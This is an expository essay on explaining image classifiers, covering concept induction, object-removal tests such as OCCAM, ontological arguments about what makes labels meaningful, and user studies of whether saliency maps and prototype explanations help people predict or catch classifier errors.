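The validation rate did not rise with context bias. Five collections are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is also good reason not to expect one, because a network can represent soil texture without using it to identify the crop, and it can base its answer on a single background cue that few units represent. Dalal and colleagues accept that their associations do not establish which features influence the classification.

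### From a concept to the activations

Concept induction is used to find a concept that describes a given unit, whereas the small mapping networks that Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe are used to look for a given concept in the activations. Manuel de Sousa Ribeiro and João Leite proposed these networks in *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021).

Mapping networks suit concepts that are spread over many units, such as the fire hydrants. The ontology's axioms can also expose some errors. If they rule out crosswalks in bathrooms and the mapping networks predict both for the same image, then one of the predictions or the axiom must be wrong. However, each concept needs its own labelled images, whereas concept induction can test every class in the hierarchy on the same annotated collection.

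Even when a mapping network finds a concept, the classifier may not use it. Hydrants stand on streets, so activations that help the classifier recognise streets may also let the mapping network detect hydrants, even if removing the hydrant from the photograph would not change any class score.

### Removing objects and recording the effects

Removing the object is the test that Russo, Giordano and colleagues (2026) describe in *OCCAM*. Their program needs only the classifier's outputs and works as follows:

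1. A multimodal language model lists the things it finds in a photograph, without a fixed vocabulary.
2. A segmentation network marks the pixels that belong to each of them.
3. An inpainting network erases one thing at a time and fills the gap to match its surroundings.
4. The classifier processes the edited image x̃, and the program records the drop in the score of the original class, f_c(x) − f_c(x̃).

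The program stores the results as an ontology that links each image to its predicted class, its concepts and the effect of each removal. A user can ask, for example, how much the score for "macaw" falls on average when the beak is removed. Unlike the Wikipedia hierarchy, this ontology describes experiments on a classifier. It does not need axioms about parrots, and the automatic reasoner mainly checks that the records have the right form.

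OCCAM tests what the classifier uses more directly than concept induction or mapping networks do, because it changes the image and measures the effect on the answer. On 15,380 images, removing a concept OCCAM had located lowered a convolutional network's score by an average of 47.2%, compared with 44.2% for concepts located by an earlier method, CE-FAM. The largest drop in each image averaged 93.9%, against 84.1% for CE-FAM. OCCAM excluded masks covering 99% or more of the image but did not otherwise adjust these figures for mask size. Larger regions usually contain more evidence, so part of its advantage may come from larger masks. Jaheen's mammogram study controlled for this by filling in regions of the same shape elsewhere in the image.

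Size also affects the conclusions drawn from the ontology. In one example, a language model used the averages to generate an explanation of the macaw class. According to this explanation, the classifier relied on "high-level category cues" such as "parrot" and "tropical bird", and much less on the beak and the eye. But the mask for "parrot" presumably covers the whole bird, including the beak and the eye. Erasing it also makes the label "macaw" false, so a large drop is the right response and shows little about how the classifier recognises macaws. Erasing something other than the subject is more informative. For pictures of volleyball, the influential concepts included hair and, for two of the classifiers, smiling faces.

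The inpainting may also affect the score. Russo and colleagues compared the original and edited images using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how much two collections of images differ overall, and found values of only 0.76 and 1.20. They conclude that removing the concepts caused the score drops. The small average distance is reassuring, but it does not rule out strange textures in individual images. The program also normally removes one thing at a time, so it can miss cues that substitute for each other, just as occlusion does when a classifier needs any two of three patches to recognize a bus.

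The team also had judges rate explanations that a language model wrote from the results. The average rating was 4.78 out of 5 when the model used the ontology, 4.31 when it used the same results as plain text, and 4.23 when it used a simple structured file. The comparison covered only five classes, and four of the five groups of ratings came from language models. The judges rated how well the explanations were grounded in a set of images, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

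OCCAM can show that a classifier uses crosswalks, but it doesn't identify the hidden units involved. Concept induction proposes names for units without testing their effect on the answer. An experimenter could combine the two by erasing the crosswalk from street photographs and checking whether the "street" score and the activation of the unit named "crosswalk" both fall. Setting that unit to zero in the original photographs, as Bau and colleagues did with their snow unit, would then show how much the score depends on it. Repeating this for every unit and concept would take far more work, and *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) lists measuring causal faithfulness at scale among the open problems of symbolic explanation.

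## The argument that symbols do not explain themselves

Guizzardi and Guarino (2023) argue in *Semantics, Ontology and Explanation* that symbols, whether names, rules or diagrams, also need explaining. By this standard, even a tested name for every hidden unit and a measured effect for every concept would only begin an explanation, because someone would still have to work out what the names refer to.

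### What makes a description true

In formal logic, a symbol gets its meaning by standing for a set, so "ham" stands for the set of hams. Guizzardi and Guarino argue that this account leaves out most of what people mean by meaning. They use a cartoon by Tom Gauld in which a farmer's frequent talk of ham, bacon and sausages is bad news for a pig called Maurice. To get the joke, a reader has to know that these foods are made of pork, that pork comes from pigs, and that Maurice is a pig, but matching each word to a set does not provide this knowledge.

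Guizzardi and Guarino call the richer kind of meaning real-world semantics. It links symbols to the kinds of things in a domain and the relations between them. By "world", they mean the world as people conceive of it. Any description rests on assumptions about what exists, and these are its ontological commitment. A metro map of Amsterdam, for instance, rests on the assumptions that there are lines, that they have directions and that they consist of stations. Guizzardi and Guarino want to make such assumptions explicit, which is a more modest aim than discovering the ultimate structure of reality.

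One statement on the map is that De Pijp station lies between Europaplein and Vijzelgracht. The stations and the line joining them make this statement true, so they are its truthmakers. They also explain why the map is useful. Changing from line 50 to line 52 at Zuid is good advice because the two lines meet there, so an explanation of the advice has to refer to the lines and stations.

Descriptions often leave out their truthmakers, the things that make them true. The Ontolog Forum gives an example from a talk by Guarino: "John and Mary are married" mentions only two people, although there has also been a wedding and there is now a marriage. In *Ontological Analysis as a Search for Truthmakers*, Guarino (2026) proposes the rule that an ontology should include whichever of these unmentioned things make the statements true. In ontological unpacking, the analyst applies this rule to an existing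 description, asking what would make each statement true and adding the answer to the model.

### Two questions about one patient

Guizzardi and Guarino's main example is a small diagram of the kind database designers draw. It has a box for people, a box for healthcare providers, and a line between them labelled "treated by". A second line, from the people box back to itself, means "has a more serious medical condition than".

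The second relation holds between medical conditions because of their severities, and does not connect the people who have them. Suppose Paul has conditions with severities of 70 and 20 on a scale of 100, and John has one with a severity of 50. Paul's first condition is more serious than John's because 70 is greater than 50. If Mary, on the other side of the world, develops a condition with a severity of 80, it is immediately more serious than any of theirs, although nothing has happened between her and them.

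"Treated by" is different. John and Twente General Hospital can both exist, with all their own properties, without the hospital treating him. Something further must bind them, which Guizzardi and Guarino call a relator. Here it is a treatment, understood as a bundle of commitments and claims that the two have towards each other. In logical notation,

treatedBy(x, y) ⟺ ∃t (Treatment(t) ∧ mediates(t, x) ∧ mediates(t, y)),

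which means that y treats x exactly when some treatment t involves them both.

If John has two providers, the original diagram does not show whether they share one treatment or give him two separate ones. Adding the treatment removes this ambiguity. In the unpacked diagram, each treatment has exactly one patient but may involve several providers.

The same diagram can also be read another way. A treatment may be an event that has already happened, so a patient is anyone who has taken part in one, including someone discharged years ago. Two hospitals might both have a database column called "patient" but mean different things by it. If they merged their records because the column names matched, a count of current patients could be badly wrong.

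Which entity answers a question depends on the alternative the asker has in mind. "Why is John treated by this hospital?" may mean "rather than by another one", and Guizzardi and Guarino then answer that there is a treatment binding him to this hospital. It may also mean "rather than not at all", and then the answer is that he has diabetes. The first answer is rather thin because it gives a truthmaker, which need not be a cause. It explains what John's being treated there consists in, but someone who asks why he chose that hospital probably wants to hear about a referral or an insurance contract.

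This use of contrasts comes from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. In *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980), he tells of a man who built a tower in 1930 in memory of a meeting with Marie Antoinette. She would have been 175 years old that year, so he made the tower 175 feet high. Her age explains why the tower is 175 feet high rather than 150, but not why it stands up rather than falling down. On van Fraassen's account, a why-question has a topic (the fact to explain), a contrast class (the topic and its alternatives) and a relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. According to AcaWiki's summary, *The pragmatic theory of explanation*, the question also assumes that the topic is true and the alternatives are false. The question of why the horse classifier responded to the animal's head rather than its legs in a tagged photograph may therefore have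 no proper answer, because the classifier responded to the source tag.

Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that, without limits on relevance, almost anything could explain almost anything. For a classifier, one sensible limit is that a reason must have influenced the output, which neither the contrast nor the truthmaker guarantees.

### The first argument and the crosswalk unit

Guizzardi and Guarino's case against treating symbols as finished explanations can be put in four steps:

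1. An explanation answers someone's request for information about the world.
2. A symbolic description answers the request only if it is clear what would make the description true.
3. Rules, decision trees and labels do not specify what would make them true.
4. Producing them therefore begins an explanation but does not finish it.

They ask the reader to imagine a large set of rules formally equivalent to a neural network. They argue that even if a person could read all the rules, calling them "inherently interpretable" would assume that symbolic models explain themselves. The diagram of patients and providers has already shown that even a small, familiar symbolic model does not explain itself. Guizzardi (2024), in *A Meaningful Road to Explanation*, adds that being symbolic is not enough to make something self-explanatory. In the 2025 class *Data semantics, explanation and interoperability*,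 Guizzardi called explaining by producing a symbolic artifact "an incomplete project resting on a false assumption". He argued that such artifacts are a starting point for explanation.

The argument also applies to explanations that seem clear, such as a bank's statement that it would have granted a loan if the applicant's annual income had been higher. The applicant may still need to know what counts as income. Guizzardi and Guarino mention a dispute after the attacks of 11 September 2001, in which compensation would be either $3.5 billion or $7 billion depending on the meaning of "occurrence", and so on how one counts events.

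Hidden units raise the same problem. Concept induction gave one unit of a scene classifier the label "cross walk", which could refer to at least three things. It could mean painted stripes, whose truthmaker is paint on a surface. It could mean a place where the law gives pedestrians certain rights, whose truthmaker includes a decision by some authority. Or it could be shorthand for a kind of street scene, made true by an arrangement of roads, buildings and traffic. Each reading leads to different predictions about when the unit will be active:

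| Photograph | Painted stripes | Legal crossing | Street scene |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white stripes on a gym floor | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| Street with a signposted crossing whose paint has worn away | Inactive | Active | Active |
| Street with no crossing | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

Unpacking the label is useful because it suggests photographs that a web search for "crosswalk" would rarely return. It also shows that any unit can detect only visible evidence of a crossing's legal status. If a city abolishes a crossing but leaves the paint and signs in place, photographs taken before and after may be identical, and the unit must then have the same activation for both.

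The second and third premises are too strong. People often explain things in words they could not define, and someone who wants to know whether a classifier relies on the road or the sky can use the label "cross walk" without settling its legal meaning. A label needs to be only as clear as the question requires. Guizzardi and Guarino come close to accepting this when they write that explanations should suit the person asking. Contrary to the third premise, some labels do have exact truth conditions. The texture descriptions in the agricultural study can be shown to be true or false by calculation, yet few readers would learn much from them. Clear truth conditions are therefore not enough to make an explanation helpful, and a helpful explanation does not always need complete ones. A weaker conclusion still holds, that a label is unfinished whenever its possible meanings would lead to different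 answers to the question at hand.

### Whether a hidden unit can refer to anything

The second argument would make the search for the right label pointless. Browne and Swift had concluded that explaining an image network requires finding the meaning of its hidden units or giving it meaningful inputs. Guizzardi and Guarino agree that there is no explanation without semantics, but they doubt that hidden units have the right kind. They rely on Walid Saba, who advises conceding defeat in Communications of the ACM's *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The argument that they take from him runs as follows:

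1. Explaining a classifier through its hidden units requires revealing what the units refer to.
2. A hidden unit's activation is a number that refers to nothing on its own.
3. Nobody can reveal a meaning that is not there.
4. Hidden units therefore cannot supply the explanation.

Saba supports this with arithmetic. If a neuron with two inputs has an activation of 0.87, infinitely many combinations of inputs and weights could have produced it. With weights of 0.5 and 0.2, for example, the inputs could be 1 and 1.85, or 1.74 and 0. Saba describes explanation as inference in reverse, from the output back to what produced it, and concludes that neural networks cannot be explained because their steps cannot be reversed.

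This part of the argument fails. The number 0.87 alone is not enough to work out how it was computed, just as 21 may be 3 × 7 or 20 + 1. But the weights of a trained network are fixed, and a program can record every input to every neuron as it processes a photograph. Backpropagation depends on such records. In *When Colorless Green DNNs Sleep Furiously in an Unexplainable Fantasy*, published in Communications of the ACM, Saba explains that symbolic systems keep track of how a result was computed with a structure such as a syntax tree or a computation graph. A neural network has a computation graph too, but the graph's parts have no names, so the real difficulty is about meaning.

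Saba also borrows from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks could not account for the systematic way thoughts combine. This claim remains disputed. *Explainability Through Systematicity* (2025) distinguishes four senses of systematicity and denies that it conflicts with neural networks, but identifies a harder form of the challenge that neural networks have yet to meet.

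The premise that a unit refers to nothing on its own is more plausible, but it is not enough to establish Saba's conclusion. He grants that hidden units together usually represent some feature, such as a cat's whiskers. If so, researchers can look for meaning in groups of units or directions in activation space. Evidence from trained classifiers supports this, since a whole layer can carry information about fire hydrants even when the unit named after them does not detect them. Some single units, such as the "airplane" unit, also have fairly stable correlates.

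Smoke correlates with fire, but it does not refer to fire as the word "fire" does, and it cannot misrepresent it. However, requiring a symbol to refer "on its own" excludes too much, because even the word "crosswalk" would refer to nothing if nobody used it. Guizzardi and Guarino themselves write that people, not computers, give meaning to the symbols in an information system. If a database designer can give a column of numbers the meaning "severity", it is not obvious why a researcher could never do the same for a unit. Naming a unit is harder, though, because the designer decides how the column will be used, whereas training has already determined what the unit does, so the researcher's name for it can be wrong.

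Guizzardi's later work is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of Saba, because the mapping networks that Confalonieri and Guizzardi describe would make little sense if activations could never relate to concepts.

### Meaning from outside the network

A more radical answer to Saba is that nobody should have expected to find meaning inside the network. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend externalism, the view that what something represents depends partly on its history and its relations to its surroundings. They compare searching for meaning in a network's weights to studying banknotes under a microscope to learn why they are valuable. The atoms, molecules and threads have no value, because the value comes from how people use the notes.

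Cappelen and Dever's main example is an invented program called SmartCredit, which gives a mortgage applicant named Lucie a credit score of 550. Bank staff can show her every calculation, including an output of 13,483 from one neuron in the middle of the network, but they can't tell her what that number indicates about her. Cappelen and Dever argue that the final score can be about credit risk because of the program's history, including its training on scores given by human assessors.

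This works well for the output of an image classifier. The score for "horse" is about horses because people labelled the training images with a word they use for horses. Hidden units have no such labels, so an externalist needs some other relation to fix what they represent. Cappelen and Dever discuss the related problem of why Jones's visual experience of a snake represents a snake and not a thin shape with patches of black, red and yellow. An externalist may answer that Jones's ancestors evolved among dangerous snakes, so the function of this ability is to detect snakes.

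The same approach could be tried on the crosswalk unit by asking how the unit helped lower the loss during training. It probably helped to separate streets from the other nine classes, which favours the reading "street scene". But stripes, crossings and streets mostly occurred together in the training photographs, and all three may have been equally useful for that purpose. The unit's history may therefore not determine which of them it represents. In that case the label has no single correct meaning, and the most accurate description is a list of the pictures that do and do not activate the unit.

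Externalism also does not explain what causes a particular output. Cappelen and Dever admit that they have revealed nothing about the reasoning behind Lucie's score, but suggest that studying a network's internal computation is the wrong way to explain it, because people have always explained their actions without knowing how their brains work. This comparison shows only that some explanations do not need such knowledge. Studying the internal computation can still help explain outputs, since Lapuschkin and colleagues discovered the horse classifier's reliance on the source tag by tracing its scores back through that computation.

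### Finding a watermark without an ontology

The horse classifier also raises a problem for Guizzardi and Guarino. The researchers exposed its reliance on the source tag by removing the tag from horse pictures and pasting it onto a picture of a car. They did not need a theory of horses, copyright or photography, and anyone who can point to the tag can repeat the experiment. The result was more useful than most explanations based on ontologies.

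Calling the result a fault still requires some semantics. Cappelen and Dever make the corresponding point about a stop sign detector that fails when someone puts a few bits of coloured tape on a sign. This is a mistake only if the system was a stop sign detector. Otherwise, the tape shows which complicated property of photographs the system had been detecting. Similarly, a program that detects "horse or source tag" works perfectly on a tagged car, and is wrong only because people intended the label to mean "horse". Everyone already understands that label well enough for this purpose, so explaining it further would add nothing. A label such as "pneumonia" is different, because doctors may disagree about whether it means a visible shadow on the radiograph, an infection or a diagnosis in the patient's records.

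A more serious objection, which also applied to the proof about the horse, is that even a careful analysis of the domain does not reveal what the network computed. Guizzardi and Guarino partly reply to this when they write that accountability requires identifying the truthmakers "about which we should explicitly collect evidence". On this view, someone still has to collect the evidence after the analysis specifies what to look for.

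Their own method distinguishes two statements that are easy to confuse. "This photograph shows a crosswalk" is true because of something in a street, whereas "This unit responds to crosswalks" is true because of how the unit's activation changes with the image. The truthmaker of the second statement is in the network, so only experiments on the network can establish it. An ontologist can state the competing hypotheses precisely, as in the table of photographs, but must run the classifier to choose between them. Much of the disagreement between ontologists and people who build saliency maps comes from treating these two statements as one.

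### Explaining the unpacked model

The unpacked diagram of patients, providers and treatments is itself made of symbols (boxes, lines and words), so if symbols don't explain themselves, neither does the diagram. Guizzardi and Guarino point to it when they write that nothing is "inherently interpretable" in symbolic models of small and familiar domains, though they may have meant the original.

In *Towards Pragmatic Explanations for Domain Ontologies*, Romanenko, Calvanese and Guizzardi (2022) argue that ontologies need explaining too, and that a good system should let users ask for an explanation of the explanation. They follow the philosopher Peter Lipton, who held that an explanation can help someone understand a fact even if the explanation itself remains unexplained. For example, a user without a theory of marriage can still learn that John and Mary are spouses because a marriage binds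 them. If the user asks for a further explanation, the system can list the legal commitments involved, give an example from the data, or explain why John cannot also be married to Clara.

The deepest level is a general ontology of objects, events and relators. Romanenko and colleagues write that it partly explains the ontology of a particular domain, while the domain ontology gives people a reason to believe the general one. They call this self-evidencing. It is circular, but not necessarily harmfully so, since a scientific theory can also explain the observations that support it. But it does not guarantee that the concepts are right, and two general ontologies could fit the same domain.

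A better defence is that unpacked models are easier to test. Software can generate examples that fit a model's rules and show them to the modeller. For the version in which treatments are events, one example had the same person as both patient and provider in a single treatment. The modeller might not have intended this, and can add a rule to exclude it. The new rule also consists of symbols, but it prevents a misunderstanding. This justifies unpacking as a way to remove particular ambiguities, but it does not support Guizzardi and Guarino's claim that an unpacked model differs from an ordinary one in nature, not only in how much it expresses.

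Some critics, including Boris Babic and colleagues, would stop trying to explain systems and instead build trust in the process that produces them. People take prescribed medicines and board aircraft without asking the doctor or the pilot for an explanation. Guizzardi and Guarino reply that this trust is reasonable only because someone in the process has clear explanations of the concepts and theories involved.

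That reply is right about concepts but goes too far about theories. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it worked, but they had to know what counted as pain or fever to tell whether it helped. Likewise, a hospital that trusts a classifier because of its test results depends on what the test labels mean. Neither side mentions that trust in the process can also be misplaced, because the process can share the system's faults. For example, the horse classifier's test photographs carried the same tags.

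Unpacking also makes a model larger, so Confalonieri and Guizzardi want to combine it with methods that simplify the result for a particular reader. For the crosswalk unit, a driver might need only the word "street", while an engineer testing a car's software might need all three readings and the photographs that distinguish them.

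## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

A driver and an engineer may need different explanations of the crosswalk unit, but researchers have to test an explanation on people to learn what they can do with it. Such tests are uncommon. *Understanding User Preferences in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Hashemi, Darejeh and Cruz, 2023) cites two earlier surveys. One found that fewer than 21% of papers on counterfactual explanations tested them on users, and the other found that fewer than 5% of papers on explainable AI as a whole did so.

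### What counts as help

Studying explanations of the horse classifier may help a person predict its answer for a new photograph, notice when that answer is wrong, discover that the source tag influences the answer, or label the photograph more accurately than they could alone. A person can have one of these abilities without the others. For example, anyone can see that "horse" is the wrong label for a car without knowing why the classifier chose it.

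*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) measures simulatability, the ability to predict the classifier's output, as the percentage of trials in which a participant picks the same class as the model, whether or not that class is correct. A participant who names the bird correctly when the model gets it wrong fails that trial. In studies of whether people make better decisions, comparing people with and without the model's help measures the combined effect of its predictions and explanations. To isolate the effect of the explanations, researchers also need a group that sees only the predictions.

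This list excludes liking an explanation and trusting the model. In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, measured by how far the model influences a person's answer. If someone first estimates 200 days, sees the model's estimate of 220 and settles on 215, they have moved 15 of the 20 days towards the model's estimate, so their "weight of advice" is 0.75. Reliance is appropriate if the person follows the model when its estimate is better than their own and ignores it when it is worse.

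### Learning to predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested simulatability on 1,150 people recruited online. Participants saw five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images, and did this three times. Some saw saliency maps with the first five images and others saw only the answers. A control group saw maps of eye-catching regions that had nothing to do with the classifier. Nobody saw a map during the predictions, so a map that merely gave away the answer could not raise the score. The score is

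utility = P(correct prediction after training with maps) / P(correct prediction after training without maps).

One classifier distinguished huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. Half of the classifier's answers shown were wrong, so knowing about dogs did not help people predict them. People without maps predicted the classifier's answers correctly about 62% of the time, and people trained with Grad-CAM did so about 82% of the time, a utility of 1.34. Occlusion and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, also helped significantly. Differences between conditions accounted for 8.9% of the variation in scores. The irrelevant control maps made people's predictions slightly less accurate.

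On a second task, telling two families of leaves apart, the plain gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped, but the effect was about half as large (4.2% of the variation). On a third task, which used a network that often confused kit foxes with red foxes, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows where the evidence is but not what it is, so highlighting the ears of both animals is little help in telling them apart. In support, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Their explanation is plausible, but with only three tasks, any other difference between the fox task and the other two could explain the failure equally well.

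Deletion scores, an automated measure of faithfulness, did not predict which maps would be useful. Some of the methods with the best scores helped people least.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, compared heatmaps with prototypes in 19 studies of 50 people each. The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small regions. The prototypes came from ProtoPNet, the network that compares parts of a bird with stored examples, and ProtoTree, which arranges such comparisons in a decision tree. In one task, participants saw a prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four classes, without the class names, and had to choose the correct class. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. The results for bird photographs were as follows:

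| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions judged correct | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Wrong predictions judged correct | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Correct class chosen, model right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Correct class chosen, model wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. Kim and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but their study had no group without explanations, so the table does not prove that the explanations caused the belief. The Grad-CAM results show more clearly that the maps carried information about the model's answer but almost none about whether to accept it. When the model was wrong, participants identified the class it had chosen 53.6% of the time and the true class 26.4% of the time.

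The comparison between methods is weaker, because each explains a different network and the researchers simplified the prototype explanations. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that the researchers hid the activation values and sorted the prototypes by class, so participants did not follow the model's actual process. Colin and colleagues object that a test should not remove complexity, because it is a property of the explanation. A full ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes, and people in the pilot studies found it overwhelming, so the simplification probably made the method look better for lay users than it is.

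In a later study of another prototype method, *EPIC* (2025), users also recognised correct predictions but struggled to identify incorrect ones. The choice of examples can make some difference. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) compared a new way of choosing similar examples with ordinary nearest neighbours. With the new examples, people rated wrong predictions as less correct (2.49 against 2.83, or about 0.6 standard deviations), while ratings of correct predictions hardly differed (4.33 and 4.35). Both groups saw examples, so the result does not show that either kind is better than none.

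### Prototypes and concepts with specialists

*Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of medical imaging, found only two studies that tested prototype explanations on people, and one of those had two participants. In the other, by Nicolson and colleagues, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's estimates, and finally with prototype explanations as well. Their average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the estimates, a large effect (Cohen's d = 1.47), and then to 14.3 with the explanations, a small and non-significant effect (d = 0.26). The model's own average error was 9.4 days, lower than the clinicians' average at any stage.

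The explanations raised average confidence only from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale and did not significantly change trust or reliance. Individual responses varied widely. One clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, another's fell from 97% to 69%, and some made larger errors with explanations than without. Ten participants are too few to rule out a modest average benefit, especially since the statistical test treated the stages as if different people had taken part in each. The evidence that clinicians varied is stronger, and neither age nor experience predicted who would benefit.

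Concept bottleneck models become more accurate when a program corrects their concepts from the dataset's labels, but people may not make those corrections. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave 12 clinicians with dermatology expertise ten skin images each and let them adjust the model's concepts with sliders. Seven used the sliders, and only 14 of their 93 adjustments changed the model's diagnosis. In a second experiment, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model that read the cards. Some groups saw only its advice, while others also saw its concepts or could change them.

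Concept-based explanations led people to agree with the model more often, but did not make their answers significantly more accurate. Adjusting the concepts often increased people's trust in the model, sometimes unjustifiably. Agreement improves decisions only if the model is right in the cases where it changes someone's mind. The model was right on 70% of the skin images in the study.

In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) tested whether people would rate a classifier lower for using an irrelevant feature. A simulated system judged whether people near railway tracks were in danger, and explained each answer by showing five images that it supposedly treated as similar to the original. If all five had the same background as the original, the system was apparently using the background. The 59 participants had watched an instruction video explaining that too much similarity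 raises doubts about whether a system will work on other images. They still rated the system about equally when the background stayed the same and when it varied (55.0 and 53.6 out of 100). Only five people clearly preferred varied backgrounds, while 14 preferred identical ones.

The participants rated how well the system had done its job, and nobody asked them to look for a shortcut, so some may have noticed the repeated background and not cared. Müller and Klausing also cite studies in which concept explanations did help people detect biases. Those explanations usually isolated the suspicious feature, such as a watermark on a radiograph, which is easier to spot than a background that recurs across five whole scenes.

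### Convincing explanations of wrong answers

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the best-known test of whether explanations protect people from a faulty model. The randomised study, published in 2023, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and asked about three possible causes. The clinicians' accuracy was 73.0% without a model. A standard model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations.

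The 2.3-point difference between the biased conditions was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so explanations may have undone part of the harm. Most of it remained, even though the explanations highlighted irrelevant evidence, such as low bone density in patients over 80, and so gave clinicians the information they needed to reject the model's advice.

Other evidence on safety is limited. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians, 33 of which had ten participants or fewer. Of the studies that explicitly measured each outcome, 25 of 33 reported better understanding, 24 of 33 more trust and 23 of 34 better decisions. Only six tested whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of those found a benefit and two found harm, including one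 in which clinicians accepted 86% of deliberately wrong predictions. Both studies that found a benefit used explanations designed to prevent this kind of error, for instance by presenting contrasting arguments.

The figure for better decisions also overstates the benefit of explanations, because it includes some of the benefit of the model's predictions. In one of the review's examples, the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the predictions alone. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. In the one real-time trial, 45 emergency physicians received predictions with Grad-CAM maps and did not change their diagnoses.

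Explanations do not always increase over-reliance. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, describes a study in which explanations helped clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject incorrect ones. It found over-reliance especially when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. Chapagai and colleagues, who tested maps of radiographs without human readers, note that a plausible map may not show why a model generalises poorly. A doctor could therefore find the maps convincing at a hospital where the model often fails.

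### Understanding and its display

In *Towards a BFO-based Ontology of Understanding in Explanatory Interactions*, Booshehri, Buschmeier and Cimiano distinguish understanding, a private mental process, from the "understanding displays" that others use to infer it, such as a nod or a relevant question. Someone can nod without understanding. A questionnaire has the same weakness because it records what people believe they understand.

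Participants in the HIVE studies rated their understanding at 3.8 out of 5 after the task and 3.5 after seeing their scores. In one study that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 27 ophthalmologists often misjudged how well they understood six kinds of output. In the ultrasound study, by contrast, clinicians who called the explanations helpful had generally improved (r = −0.74 between helpfulness and change in error), but there were only ten participants, and they gave these ratings after finishing the task.

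In the largest controlled comparison in the review, 118 people saw counterfactual images, LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, and counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, and the instruments listed in the review were mainly questionnaires. The result is therefore good evidence that people prefer counterfactuals, but weaker evidence that counterfactuals would help them catch more errors.

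Asking people to predict the classifier's answer is a better test, but it can also mislead. Someone might correctly predict "horse" for every photograph of a paddock without knowing that the classifier relies on the source tag those photographs usually carry. A photograph of a car with the same tag would reveal this gap, so the test images need to separate cues that normally occur together.

### Ontologies and their users

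The case for ontologies rests largely on whether they help people understand explanations, so it needs user tests as much as the case for saliency maps does. Confalonieri and Guizzardi cite work on decision trees that imitate an opaque classifier, with a loan decision as the example. People found the trees easier to understand when an ontology steered the program towards more general concepts. However, a loan application already consists of named facts and an image consists of pixels, so this result may not carry over to image classifiers.

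The evidence described so far for image classifiers consists of judgements about the explanations themselves. People found GPT-4's names for hidden units easier to understand than those from concept induction, and OCCAM's judges, most of them language models, preferred explanations written with its ontology. Neither result shows that an ontology helps anyone predict a classifier's output or catch its mistakes. Confalonieri and Guizzardi list evaluating human understanding as an open challenge.

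### Explanations for developers

One possible reason for the disappointing clinical results is that doctors were the wrong audience. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* notes that engineers want explanations for debugging, whereas clinicians care about the medical relevance of the output. In its example, inspection of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care showed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor, so the model could fail if visiting habits changed. An explanation that reveals such a fault before the model is used is helpful even if no doctor sees it.

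This is a good reason to judge explanations by different standards for different users. Finding the source tag in the horse photographs was a success by the developers' standard, and the husky experiment shows that even lay people can learn from maps how a classifier that relies on a shortcut will behave. Furby and colleagues describe work in which people removed misleading concepts from a model after its data had changed. Removing the concepts they chose worked better than removing concepts at random and came close to retraining the model.

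But a list of discovered faults leaves out the faults that developers missed and the time they spent on false leads. A fair test would give developers a mix of sound classifiers and classifiers with planted shortcuts, and let only some of the developers use explanations. Researchers could then measure what the explanations contributed by comparing how many shortcuts each group found and how many sound classifiers each group wrongly flagged as faulty.
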